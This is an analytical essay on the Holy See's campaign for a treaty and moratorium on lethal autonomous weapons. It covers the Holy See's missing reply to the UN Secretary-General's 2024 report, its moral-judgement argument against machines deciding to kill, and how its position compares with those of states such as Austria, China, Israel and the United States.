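# The Holy See and the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on autonomous weapons

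## The 2024 report and the missing Holy See reply

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, wants a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons systems and, until states conclude one, a moratorium (an agreed temporary halt) on developing and using them. In the summer of 2024, UN Secretary-General António Guterres published *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a report based on written replies from governments and other bodies. UN officials had invited the Holy See to reply, but the report's contents list has no entry for the Holy See.

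The missing reply is a little surprising, because Holy See diplomats were speaking about these weapons before and while the UN collected replies. In September 2023 Archbishop Paul Gallagher, who runs the Holy See's foreign relations, called in the General Assembly for immediate treaty talks and a moratorium (CathNews NZ, 2023). The Holy See Mission's *Statement at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons*, from the same year, backed Guterres's call for a treaty by 2026. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's observer at the UN in Geneva, raised the Church's ethical concerns at a meeting of government experts in March 2024, according to Merlo's *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) describes a paper from November 2026 in which the Holy See again asked for a moratorium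 and a binding treaty.

### What the weapons are

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Austria used nearly those words in its reply to Guterres. Some other governments drew on a similar working definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body with a recognised role in promoting the law of armed conflict. In 2024, however, states had still not agreed on a definition or on what it should cover. Several wanted to exclude certain anti-aircraft and missile defence systems, arguing that these are defensive, run on deterministic algorithms and have been in service for decades without legal controversy.

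States also disagreed about the word "lethal", which the UN keeps in its titles (hence the common abbreviation LAWS). Austria found no basis for it in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, because that law protects civilians from injury as well as death. *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) reports that China opposed dropping the word because doing so would complicate the discussion and could delay it further. Automated Decision Research, which published the overview, is the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that wants a treaty.

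Much of the argument is about how much control people must keep. The proposed standard is usually called "meaningful human control", but its content is disputed. Austria's version starts with a working understanding of the weapon and an adequate assessment of the setting where it will be used. These lead to limits on the weapon's operating time, area of operation, number of engagements and types of target. Several governments added that human input is not enough if it has no material effect on how the system selects or engages a target. Australia does not accept the standard because it finds no express requirement of human control in IHL.

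Diplomats call a treaty, or a protocol added to an existing treaty, a legally binding instrument. Unlike a political declaration, it binds the states that join it. Austria favours a two-tier approach, in which the instrument would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

### A state without a vote

*The Holy See and Religious Freedom* (2018), a briefing from the CSCE, a US government commission on European security, describes the Holy See as the universal government of a religion, as distinct from a territorial state. The Holy See nevertheless conducts diplomacy in its own right. According to CNEWA's *The Holy See at the United Nations*, it and Palestine are the UN's two observer states, alongside the 193 members. It can address the General Assembly, as Gallagher did, but it cannot vote there.

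Governments have held most of their talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose parties meet in Geneva. The talks began in May 2014 and now continue in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can stop a proposal. In *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024), Human Rights Watch blames a handful of major military powers for repeatedly using that rule to block treaty negotiations.

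The Holy See is active in Geneva. It submitted a working paper to the convention's Sixth Review Conference, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* lists it among the speakers. That listing does not by itself prove that the Holy See is a full party to the treaty, since the ICRC and Human Rights Watch are also listed.

A written reply to the Secretary-General was particularly attractive for an observer state. The Holy See could not vote for the resolution that led to the report, but it could answer the Secretary-General's request on the same terms as France or India, because the General Assembly had asked for the views of "Member States and observer States" in the same clause.

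### How the report came about

Austria and 43 co-sponsoring states brought the draft resolution to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The committee approved it on 1 November 2023, as recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December as resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions.

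The UN General Assembly's two-page resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) stressed the urgency of addressing the problem, "in particular" through the expert group in Geneva, but did not open treaty negotiations. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to seek the views of member and observer states on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns and on the role of humans in the use of force, and to write a substantive report reflecting the full range of those views. It also asked him to invite views from international and regional organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and to put these in an annex.

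On 1 February 2024 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs sent a note verbale, a formal diplomatic note, to all member and observer states. This is the basis for saying that the UN invited the Holy See, an observer state. The office included in the report the replies it received by 25 May, and undertook to post later ones on its website in their original language.

The report is dated 1 July 2024, but the UN did not release it until 6 August, according to Klare and Liang's article for the Arms Control Association, *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. Fewer than twenty of its 179 pages are the report itself. They mostly summarize what states wrote, arranged by subject (definitions, risks and benefits, the talks so far, and next steps), and end with Guterres's own observations. The remaining 160 pages are annexes: Annex I reproduces the replies of states and the European Union,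 and Annex II those of the ICRC and civil society groups.

UN officials drew the summary only from the replies of member and observer states, without naming the states that held each view. They attributed views to "States", "several States" or "some States", or wrote that "the view was expressed". Only the annexes link views to particular governments. Even if a line in the summary resembles something a Holy See diplomat once said, that is not evidence that it came from the Holy See.

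### Looking for the reply

Annex I has 43 entries for individual states. The last, on page 116, is for the State of Palestine, so the UN did include an observer state that replied. There are also two joint replies, one from 22 countries (mostly Latin American, with Spain, Portugal and Andorra) and one from 14, including Kazakhstan, Nigeria, the Philippines and Palestine. The Holy See is in neither group and has no entry in Annex II.

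A total published by Klare and Liang also suggests that the report contains no reply from the Holy See. They say the report covers the views of 73 states. The contents list gives the same total if one counts the member states with their own entries, those that joined a group reply, and the remaining members of the European Union, but not Palestine. Klare and Liang may have counted differently, but the Holy See is not among the 73 states in this count.

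The Holy See probably sent nothing by 25 May, though the contents list is not a fully reliable guide, because a document can reach the Secretary-General without getting a separate entry. Austria mentioned in its reply that it had also submitted the summary of a conference it hosted in April, and that summary is not listed separately. UN officials may have treated a conference paper differently from a government's reply, or placed it with Austria's.

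The larger uncertainty is whether the Holy See replied late. The report's contents list certainly does not include every reply. An overview by Automated Decision Research, written just before the report came out, counted 91 replies, including 58 from states, groups of states or intergovernmental organisations. Annex I has 46 such entries. The overview also counted 49 individual states where the annex has 43, and it summarised separate replies from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Brazil and Chile, none of which has its own entry in the report. The missing replies most likely arrived late. The disarmament office keeps replies as separate files in its online library, where a late text from the Holy See would belong. Searches for one have found nothing, which makes a late reply less likely but does not rule it out. The overview predates the report's release, so it cannot show what the office may have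 posted afterwards.

The Holy See Mission's *Statement at the United Nations Disarmament Commission*, delivered in April 2024 while the request for views was still open, cites in its footnotes a "Submission of the Holy See" that could easily be mistaken for the missing reply. This submission is the working paper for the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, which took place in 2021, two years before the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241. It is a useful source for the Holy See's views, but it is not a reply to the Secretary-General's request.

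### The Vienna summary

The Holy See's name could have reached Guterres by one indirect route, a conference that Austria hosted in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. The conference, called "Humanity at the Crossroads", had delegates from 144 states and more than a thousand participants, and it featured a message from Pope Francis. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* places Monsignor Giuseppe Francone of the Holy See in the opening session, straight after the Austrian foreign minister, presumably to deliver the pope's message.

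At the close of the Vienna conference, Austria issued a Chair's Summary, which it had mentioned in its reply. Such a summary is the host's account of a meeting, and the other participants do not negotiate it line by line. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* quotes the summary's central demand, that "human control must prevail in the use of force". The Austrian chair also called the targeting of people a most pressing ethical issue, warned that autonomous weapons could lower the political threshold for using force, and affirmed a commitment to work urgently for an international legal instrument.

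Austria then invited the states that had attended to associate themselves with the summary's key points before it went to the Secretary-General, according to *Vienna Conference* by Article 36, a British campaign group whose director spoke on one of the panels. Automated Decision Research reported that 32 states had endorsed the summary by August. No list of the 32 has come to light, so it is unknown whether the Holy See is one of them. Its place in the opening session does not show that it endorsed the summary, because Austria also gave the floor to governments with very different views, including Russia and the United States. *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero* (Balestrero, 2024), delivered to the expert group on 26 August, welcomed the conference's attention to ethics, but a government can do that without endorsing anything. Even a confirmed endorsement would be support for an Austrian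 paper rather than a reply in the Holy See's own words.

### How much to read into the gap

The lack of a Holy See reply probably does not mean much. By the count that gives 73 states with a reply, about 120 of the UN's 193 member states have none in the report, whether alone, in a group or through the European Union. South Africa, Türkiye and Indonesia all spoke in Vienna, but they are also missing from the contents list. Many governments with views on autonomous weapons did not send them to the disarmament office by 25 May.

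There is no known public explanation from the Holy See for the missing reply. Its diplomats may have felt that their statements in New York and Geneva were already on record, or a reply may have been lost or arrived late. Indifference does not fit with Balestrero's call to the expert group for a treaty and a moratorium less than three weeks after the report's release.

The General Assembly had asked for an annex of the views that the Secretary-General received, and a speech to the expert group in Geneva did not count as a reply. A delegate who opened the report that autumn to learn where governments stood would have found an entry for Palestine but none for the Holy See. Readers have to look for the Holy See's case in its speeches and working papers, most of them addressed to the parties in Geneva.

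## What the Holy See asked for and why

The Holy See had been making its case in Geneva for about ten years when the Secretary-General asked governments for their views. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi's *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones, November 14, 2013* comes from an annual meeting of the CCW's parties. The Holy See's main argument is that machines lack the moral judgement needed for a decision to kill. This argument goes back at least to Tomasi's speech at a CCW experts' meeting on 13 May 2014, which Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) reproduces in full.

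The Holy See then produced working papers, including one from 2015 on ethical questions and one from 2016 called *Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The Caritas in Veritate Foundation (2021), a Catholic foundation, reprinted both. In December 2021 the Holy See gave the CCW's Sixth Review Conference a paper titled *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which its diplomats were still citing in 2024. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3. The speeches around that paper present the ethical concerns much more clearly than the framework.

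### The demands

Balestrero stated the demands most concisely on 26 August 2024, when he told the expert group that it was "of the utmost urgency" to produce a solid legally binding instrument. In the meantime, he wanted an immediate moratorium on developing and using the weapons. He also wanted people to keep control over lethal force. Holy See diplomats had asked for the same things in 2021 and were still asking for them in 2026, though the wording varies, sometimes in ways that matter.

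The moratorium is one example. In an October 2024 statement on conventional weapons to the First Committee, the Holy See urged all states to "refrain from developing such weapons" until a treaty exists. It did not mention use or a moratorium, and a state can refrain without waiting for others to agree. The wording was probably shortened because the speech was brief and also had to cover small arms and landmines. But the Holy See did not say in October or in August what counts as "development", such as whether it includes laboratory research, or suggest how to check that states were observing a halt.

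How much the treaty would ban is also unclear. In November 2018 Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, then the observer in Geneva, asked the CCW's parties to make the "courageous and enlightened decision" to prohibit the weapons, according to Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018). By March 2024 Balestrero was urging the expert group to discuss both prohibition and regulation, as Merlo reported. In August he backed the chair's plan to identify systems "wholly or partially incompatible" with IHL and set "prohibitions and restrictions accordingly", taking ethical considerations into account. Presumably the wholly incompatible systems would be prohibited and the partially incompatible ones restricted, but he did not say so.

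In its October general statement to the First Committee, the Holy See welcomed the Secretary-General's recommendation of a treaty against weapons that operate "without human control or supervision". This sounds like a return to the outright ban, but it is hard to tell, because a ban on weapons without human control covers many systems or very few depending on what counts as control.

The Holy See has asked for a definition of control more often than it has offered one. The chair's August 2024 draft, known as the rolling text because he revised it as the talks went on, contained the phrases "appropriate control" and "human judgement". Balestrero welcomed both but asked for "more clarity and common understanding" of them. The October general statement uses the phrase "controlled solely by humans" for lethal autonomous weapons. This wording is odd because a weapon under the sole control of humans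 would not be autonomous in the usual sense.

At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, the Holy See came closest to defining the human supervision it wanted. Zengarini's *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* reports that Monsignor John Putzer, speaking for the Holy See, called for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision" and explained each adjective. Supervision is adequate if it preserves ethical principles and secures compliance with IHL. It is meaningful if concern for the human person guides research, development and use, even where no specific law applies. It is consistent if it ensures that the weapon can never contradict the main purpose or result that the human authority has prescribed. An engineer could try to test only the last of these conditions. Putzer's explanation, as Zengarini reports it, includes none of the practical limits that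 Austria later listed.

The Holy See also proposed an international agency on artificial intelligence. Its Mission renewed the call in April 2024, citing paragraph 24 of WP.3. The model was nuclear governance, where states founded the International Atomic Energy Agency before they concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the two then complemented each other. In 2021, Putzer had described the proposed agency mainly as a way for all states to share knowledge for peaceful uses. Such an agency would not stop anyone from building a weapon, but it might make restraint more attractive to poorer countries that fear losing access to the technology.

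### The argument from moral judgement

The reasoning behind the demands runs roughly as follows:

1. Using lethal force lawfully and ethically takes moral judgement.
2. Only human beings are capable of moral judgement.
3. A machine therefore cannot properly make the decision to kill, and nobody may hand that decision to one.

The first premise draws on international humanitarian law. The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Tomasi argued in 2014 that neither telling combatants from civilians nor weighing "military gain and human suffering" in the heat of war is a technical matter of programming. The claim seems stronger for proportionality, because military advantage and civilian harm have no common unit of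 measurement. Distinction is partly a matter of perception, and sensors may do some of it well, but recognising that a fighter is trying to surrender is harder.

It is somewhat awkward for the Church to argue about the ethical use of force when its last two popes have moved away from the idea of a just war. The October 2024 general statement includes Pope Francis's line that "wars are not just, but only peace is just". Holy See diplomats seem to deal with this by arguing within IHL, which applies to both sides however a war began. This lets them argue that some ways of fighting are worse than others even if every war is wrong.

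Balestrero cited WP.3 for the second premise. He said in August 2024 that no set of algorithms, "no matter how complex", could replicate the human capacity for moral judgement. In March he had called machines "objects and not subjects", unable to think, feel, decide or answer for what they do. *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*, in the National Catholic Register, quotes a 2021 version of the argument, which is that this capacity cannot be "programmed into" a machine.

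These formulas combine two claims that would be better kept separate, one of which is about performance. The Holy See said in its *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* that the weapons can never be "morally responsible subjects capable of complying with international humanitarian law". If this means that machines will break the law more often than soldiers do, it is a prediction, and a system that broke the law less often would refute it.

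The other claim is about what a machine is, so test results can neither support nor refute it. Tomasi considered a weapon fitted with an "ethical governor", software meant to keep it within the rules of distinction and proportionality. Even if the software worked, he said, it would not be enough, because humans would still have no meaningful part in the decision. He admitted that soldiers often fall short in battle. I suspect this claim causes most of the disagreement with military planners, since it commits the Holy See to rejecting a weapon even if it killed fewer civilians.

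### Choices and decisions

Pope Francis put this second claim in terms of choices and decisions in his address to the G7 leaders in Italy on 14 June 2024, which Balestrero quoted in August. Francis said that machines make technical choices using algorithms, while humans can both choose and decide "in their hearts". A decision requires practical evaluation, and an ethical decision also considers the values at stake and the duties that follow from them, as well as the outcome.

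Suppose a drone's software compares a truck with stored images, finds a 93 per cent match with a missile launcher and ranks it first among the available targets. In Francis's terms, that is a choice. A decision would include considering whether the truck is worth attacking when people are standing next to it, and being prepared to answer for the attack if the match is wrong.

The distinction between a machine's choice and a human decision is not a very strong argument against a sceptic. If a decision by definition happens in a human heart, then the definition alone rules out a machine making one, whatever the machine does. The distinction works better as an account of what an automated strike would lack. Francis also ruled out the algorithmic choice, telling the G7 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". He asked the leaders ultimately to ban the use of such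 weapons, with a commitment to greater human control as the first step towards a ban rather than a substitute for one.

The appeal to human dignity comes from the same speech. Francis said that human dignity itself depends on keeping a space for human control over the choices of AI programs. He was talking about everyone who might come to depend on a machine's choices, and only partly about war. In its papers on weapons, the Holy See more often refers to the dignity of the victim.

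Putzer and Balestrero also appealed to public conscience, a term from the Martens Clause, which has appeared in treaties on the law of war since 1899. The clause leaves people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule covers them. Putzer invoked it in 2021. Balestrero spoke in August 2024 of an "ever-growing 'conscience publique'", and in October the Holy See told the First Committee that the weapons violate public conscience. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon illegal by itself. Balestrero's evidence was also thin. He pointed to the Vienna conference and others like it, which reflect the views of diplomats and campaigners more than those of the public.

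### The commander's decision

The difficulty in moving from the Holy See's premises to its conclusion is that a person always switches the weapon on. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, argues that people are always in control of these weapons because they design them, assign their missions and decide when and where to use them. If that is right, the commander makes the moral judgement before launch by weighing the target and the likely harm, and the machine carries out the order much as a cruise missile would. One could then accept everything the Holy See believes about machines and still see no objection to the weapon, because nobody has handed a decision over to it.

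The Holy See's speeches contain the elements of a reply, though its diplomats have not presented them as one. Part of the reply concerns what a commander can know. Putzer said that only humans "understand the connections between cause and effect". But a commander who sends a weapon over a town for six hours does not know who will be in the street in the fifth hour, and can hardly have weighed the harm to them. Learning systems make this worse, because the weapon might not even attack the kind of target the commander approved. In a statement to the expert group on 3 August 2021, reported by Catholic Review (2021), the Holy See's Geneva mission warned that a swarm of small drones might misidentify targets because of an unnoticed bias picked up from limited data.

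In his 2014 speech, Tomasi also raised the question of mercy. He cited studies of soldiers suggesting that people are naturally averse to killing, and that this aversion sometimes shows in moments of compassion on the battlefield. When a commander has approved an attack hours earlier, no one can look at a particular person and decide not to fire.

I think the best reply is a comparison with landmines. In a First Committee statement of 24 October 2025, the Holy See (2025) objected that anyone can set off an anti-personnel mine by accident, "especially innocent civilians", and said that the same concern applies to all weapons without meaningful human control. A soldier who lays a mine has also decided when and where to use it. Most governments have nevertheless joined a treaty banning these mines, although several had withdrawn shortly before the Holy See spoke. The comparison doesn't require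 a theory about the minds of machines, because people already regard some acts of placing a weapon as too remote from the eventual death to count as a decision about it.

But a mine can lie in the ground for decades. A missile that spends ten minutes searching an empty stretch of sea for a warship is much closer to an ordinary aimed weapon, and its commander may know nearly everything that matters. The more narrowly a commander sets the task, the weaker the reply becomes. Putzer more or less concedes this, because a weapon that can never depart from its prescribed purpose would pass Putzer's test of consistency. So the argument supports tight limits on time, place and target better than it supports a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets. That is compatible with the "prohibitions and restrictions" Balestrero accepted in Geneva, but harder to reconcile with Francis's "ever".

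Tomasi also warned of an "accountability vacuum" in which nobody could be held sufficiently accountable for a machine's violations of the law. Governments could fill the vacuum by making the commander answerable, and accountability is one of the four pillars of Deveraux's proposed framework, along with certification, authority and restriction. But it may be unfair to punish a commander for a strike that nobody could have predicted, and if courts hesitate for that reason, some violations would still leave nobody sufficiently accountable.

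Some of the Holy See's reasons do not depend on moral judgement and would apply even if the commander made a perfectly good decision. Tomasi argued that leaders who expect no casualties on their own side will find it politically easier to go to war, and that other countries will soon copy whatever the large powers build.

### From Francis to Leo XIV

The Holy See's position changed little after Pope Francis died in April 2025. On 22 May, two weeks after the election of Leo XIV, the Holy See (2025) again supported a treaty to prohibit the weapons and described human control as a matter of both moral responsibility and legal accountability. At the Security Council on 25 September, the Holy See (2025) called for an immediate moratorium on "the development or use" of the weapons and for a binding instrument to keep life-and-death decisions under "meaningful human control". In its First Committee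 statement a month later, it extended its earlier plea not to develop the weapons to cover their use as well.

In December 2025, Leo himself warned that political and military leaders were increasingly escaping responsibility by delegating decisions about life and death to machines, according to Payne (2026) in *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*.

By early 2026 the Holy See's demand for a halt conflicted with US policy. Crux (2026) reported that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the armed forces in January to build more AI and autonomy into their planning and experiments. In February Monsignor Daniel Pacho told the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing forum for arms-control negotiations in Geneva, that states should immediately establish a moratorium on the development and use of autonomous weapons. He said that when these weapons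 become the combatants, human moral judgement and "the burden of responsibility" disappear, which lowers the threshold for conflict.

Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, came out on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching, so it carries more weight for Catholics than a diplomat's speech. In the encyclical's central sentence on weapons, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), Leo writes that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". He says the decision must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". The word "opaque" may extend the rule beyond autonomous weapons to software that only recommends targets to a person who cannot see how it chose them.

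Leo also wants responsibility "clearly defined at every stage", from the people who design a system to those who rely on it. This differs from Tomasi's view of a responsibility vacuum. If designers and users can each carry a defined share, good rules might solve the problem, and on this point Leo is closer to Deveraux than one might expect.

In these passages of the encyclical, Leo asks for strict control but does not explicitly ask for a ban or a treaty. He comes closest to asking for a treaty in paragraph 200, where, according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB) summary, he calls for a shared international framework to curb the arms race and protect civilians and infrastructure. The Human Rights Watch article indirectly supports this reading. The organisation co-founded the campaign for a treaty and would surely have quoted a papal demand for one if it had found it, but its headline refers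 to "strict regulation". This does not mean that Leo had dropped the older demands. Popes do not usually draft arms-control proposals in encyclicals, and his diplomats continued to make those demands.

On 30 October 2026, in a post on X before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, Pope Leo came closer to calling for a ban. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, reports that he urged governments to move toward banning the weapons, and Constantin (2026), in *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI*, reports a call for a ban. Leo also repeated the encyclical's demand for human oversight in nearly the same words.

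The Holy See then submitted a working paper to the conference, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, dated 19 November. Much of it restates the old argument. Machines "can make only calculations", whereas moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising others as people, according to extracts in Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026). The Holy See also borrowed the encyclical's phrase about effective, self-aware and responsible control. Separately from the moral argument, it warned that algorithms on opposing sides might interact in unforeseen ways and set off an escalation that nobody could stop.

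The paper is much more specific than the 2024 speeches about what a treaty should prohibit. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes a renewed call for a moratorium, together with a "clear and specific prohibition" on systems that target people and on any whose use would foreseeably lead to "accidental human casualties". The quoted sentence seems to make the prohibition part of the moratorium. InfoVaticana instead places it in the permanent treaty, which would regulate all other systems. This two-tier approach seems the more natural reading of the proposal as a whole.

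This line fits the moral argument better than the earlier one about weapons "without human control". The argument was always about killing people, and it gives no strong reason to forbid a system that shoots down incoming missiles over open water. The clause on accidental casualties, however, could forbid more than IHL does. IHL allows an attack despite expected civilian deaths if they are not excessive. Taken literally, the Holy See's wording would forbid an autonomous attack on a tank or a radar station if the attacker expected even one bystander to die.

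## How the Holy See's position compares with states' replies

Most governments that replied to the Secretary-General wanted at least part of what the Holy See wanted. Automated Decision Research, part of the campaign for a treaty, classified the 58 replies it had from governments and intergovernmental bodies. It found clear support for a treaty in 35 replies and for some kind of prohibition or regulation in 47. Thirty-six favoured a standard of human control, and 27 favoured the CCW as the forum. Only 12 raised a ban on systems that target people, which the Holy See made central to its working paper two years later.

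These figures describe only the governments that wrote in, about a quarter of the UN's membership. Governments that wanted a treaty had more reason to write than those content with existing law. In one sentence the researchers call all 58 replies "submissions made by individual states", but only 49 came from individual states, so the 35 could be 60 per cent of the 58 or 71 per cent of the 49. The lower figure is more likely, since the 58 include replies from bodies such as the Caribbean Community, which also called for a treaty. Replies also don't match countries one to one. The Caribbean Community counts once for its whole membership, while Costa Rica answered alone and also signed both joint replies.

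Argentina is hard to classify. Automated Decision Research lists it as a supporter of a treaty, and in 2022 it helped propose one, as a sixth protocol to the CCW. But in its reply published by the United Nations, Argentina did not directly ask for treaty negotiations. It wanted political declarations, codes of conduct and market rules as well as binding instruments, and it insisted that no measure limit a state's right to develop, acquire or use autonomous technologies. When sponsors of the draft protocol promoted it again in a joint reply in 2024, Argentina did not sign.

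### Positions side by side

The Holy See's row in the table draws on its speeches and 2026 working paper. The rows for the United States and Russia draw mainly on their conduct in Geneva, and the others on the replies. Palestine's row describes the joint reply it signed with 13 other countries.

| | New treaty? | What it would ban | Human control | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holy See | Yes, with a moratorium until then | Systems that target people or would foreseeably cause accidental casualties | "Effective, self-aware and responsible" | CCW, with appeals in the General Assembly |
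| Austria | Yes, by 2026 | Systems nobody can adequately predict, explain or control; some targeting of people | Meaningful control, with limits on time, area and targets | Left open |
| State of Palestine | Yes, as soon as possible | Systems people cannot use with meaningful control | A person can judge an attack's effects morally and legally | Draft protocol to the CCW |
| Germany | Yes | Systems outside human control and the chain of command | A "framework" covering design and use | CCW |
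| China | Yes, for "unacceptable" systems | "Unacceptable" systems only | AI always under human control | CCW, by consensus |
| Israel | No | Nothing new | Sometimes useful, never a rule in itself | CCW, by consensus |
| United States | Resisted a binding mandate in 2026 | No new ban proposed in the 2026 talks | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (Pentagon policy) | CCW, by consensus |
| Russia | Refused to "negotiate" one in 2026 | Objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions" | For each state to decide | CCW, by consensus |

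Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons propose very different terms. Suppose an army sends a drone over a marked area for two hours to find and attack enemy soldiers, and nobody approves the individual strikes. The Holy See's 2026 proposal would ban the drone because it targets people. Fiji asked for the same prohibition in its reply. Austria would ban systems that select people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person", but it did not say whether all automated targeting of people does so.

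Germany would probably allow the drone, under regulation. It defines a lethal autonomous weapons system as one that acts outside human control and a responsible chain of command, allows no further human intervention, and can set its own objectives or change its mission without human validation. An army seems to have little reason to want such a weapon. Germany also excludes missile defences such as the Patriot. France draws a similar line between "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons. Commanders could assign a partially autonomous weapon to identify, select and engage targets within limits of time and space.

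A treaty based on Germany's position could therefore still allow the kind of weapon the Holy See objects to most. This difference was easy to miss in 2024, because the Holy See still referred to weapons "without human control or supervision", a phrase Germany could accept. The Holy See's position in the 2026 paper is closer to Fiji's.

The states' replies were also more practical about control. The Holy See used three adjectives to describe the person in charge, whereas France listed what that person must be able to do, including predicting and explaining the weapon's behaviour and approving any substantial change to its mission. Finland added that human involvement does not always require a constant connection to the machine. Palestine and its partners came closest to the Holy See's concern, because they wanted control to let a human make "moral and legal judgments" about whether an attack's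 effects are acceptable.

Many states shared the Holy See's underlying ethical position. Egypt wrote that even if an algorithm could determine what is lawful, "it can never be programmed to determine what is ethical", which is close to the Holy See's argument about moral judgement but without the theology. Costa Rica objected that delegating life-and-death decisions reduces human beings to data points. Ireland argued that the use of force requires value-based human judgement in each context, and that handing this judgement to a weapon is neither legally feasible nor ethically desirable. But Egypt wanted to prohibit only "fully autonomous" weapons and regulate other military uses of AI, so agreement on the ethics does not determine how much a state wants to ban.

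Calls for a moratorium were much rarer. Austria, Germany, France, China and Israel did not ask for one, and neither did Palestine and its partners in their joint reply. UN officials did record a suggestion that states declare a moratorium on developing the weapons until they adopt an instrument. They wrote "the suggestion was made" rather than "several States", so it probably came from one government or very few.

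### China's two categories

China proposed sorting lethal autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" systems. States would consider a legal instrument to prohibit the unacceptable systems and would take measures to reduce the risks of the acceptable ones. In its summary, Automated Decision Research wrote that China also sought a legal instrument for the acceptable systems. This does not match the UN's English translation, but the researchers had warned readers about possible translation errors.

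China's model is the CCW protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans only military lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. A similar ban on autonomous weapons would presumably cover only some of them. China argued that blanket bans or restrictions would undermine states' legitimate defence, and it wanted agreement on definitions before any negotiation.

In its reply, China referred to five characteristics of unacceptable systems that it had proposed to the expert group in 2022. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, a working off switch is enough to make it acceptable. The drone that hunts soldiers would easily be allowed. On that reading, China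 could sign its preferred treaty and give up almost nothing, though it would accept the principle that some autonomous weapons are illegal in themselves.

### The case against a treaty

Israel argued in particular detail that existing law is enough. It wrote that IHL applies to every weapon and provides "a sufficient legal framework" for any future use of these systems in armed conflict. Russia and the United Kingdom have taken broadly the same position in Geneva. Israel's main reason is that many of the rules depend on context. A system might be lawful against tanks in an empty desert and unlawful in a town, so Israel thought it a mistake to judge a system's legality from its capabilities alone, without considering where people will use it and what human input it will have.

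Some governments were doubtful about a treaty rather than firmly opposed to one. Canada acknowledged that a treaty was one option but found it unclear what legal gaps a treaty would fill. Japan wanted "effective rules" and did not think they had to be legally binding. It put more weight on consensus and on including the technologically advanced states.

The claim that IHL is sufficient mostly responds to the legal argument that the law has gaps. The Holy See's moral objection would apply even if the law had no gaps, because Tomasi had rejected even a machine that followed the rules perfectly. Israel's point about context is relevant to the moral argument, however, because it leads back to the commander's judgement before launch.

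Israel also objected to the concept of control. It found no requirement of human control in international law and wrote that control is "not an end in and of itself", though it may help states meet other obligations. It viewed predictability and reliability the same way, and warned that treating such concepts as rules would cause legal and practical problems. UN officials recorded a similar view from a government they did not name, which held that a focus on meaningful human control was not useful and that no single standard would suit every case.

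The United States prefers to talk about judgement. Pentagon policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The wording makes sense because an operator who presses a button each time the software recommends a strike has formal control but may be exercising no judgement.

The United States and the Holy See are closer here than their positions on a treaty suggest, because both arguments are about judgement. The Holy See values control mainly as a way to ensure that humans exercise that judgement. They disagree about whether a commander can exercise enough judgement before launch. Israel's objection is stronger as a legal argument, but it does not show that a decision to kill without human control would be morally acceptable.

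The most ambitious argument is that autonomous weapons could make war more humane. Israel wrote that they may serve humanitarian considerations as well as military necessity, and that armies can use them to uphold international humanitarian law. India agreed that emerging technologies could improve compliance and warned against stigmatising them. Germany, which wants a treaty, also conceded that human decision-making "is not infallible". If this argument is right, it refutes the prediction that machines will break the law more often than soldiers, but not the Holy See's claim about the nature of machines.

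Neither side offered much battlefield evidence. Israel and India gave no data in their replies. Ireland, which warned of biased targeting, relied largely on civilian examples, including a review of 133 biased AI systems, 44 per cent of which showed gender bias.

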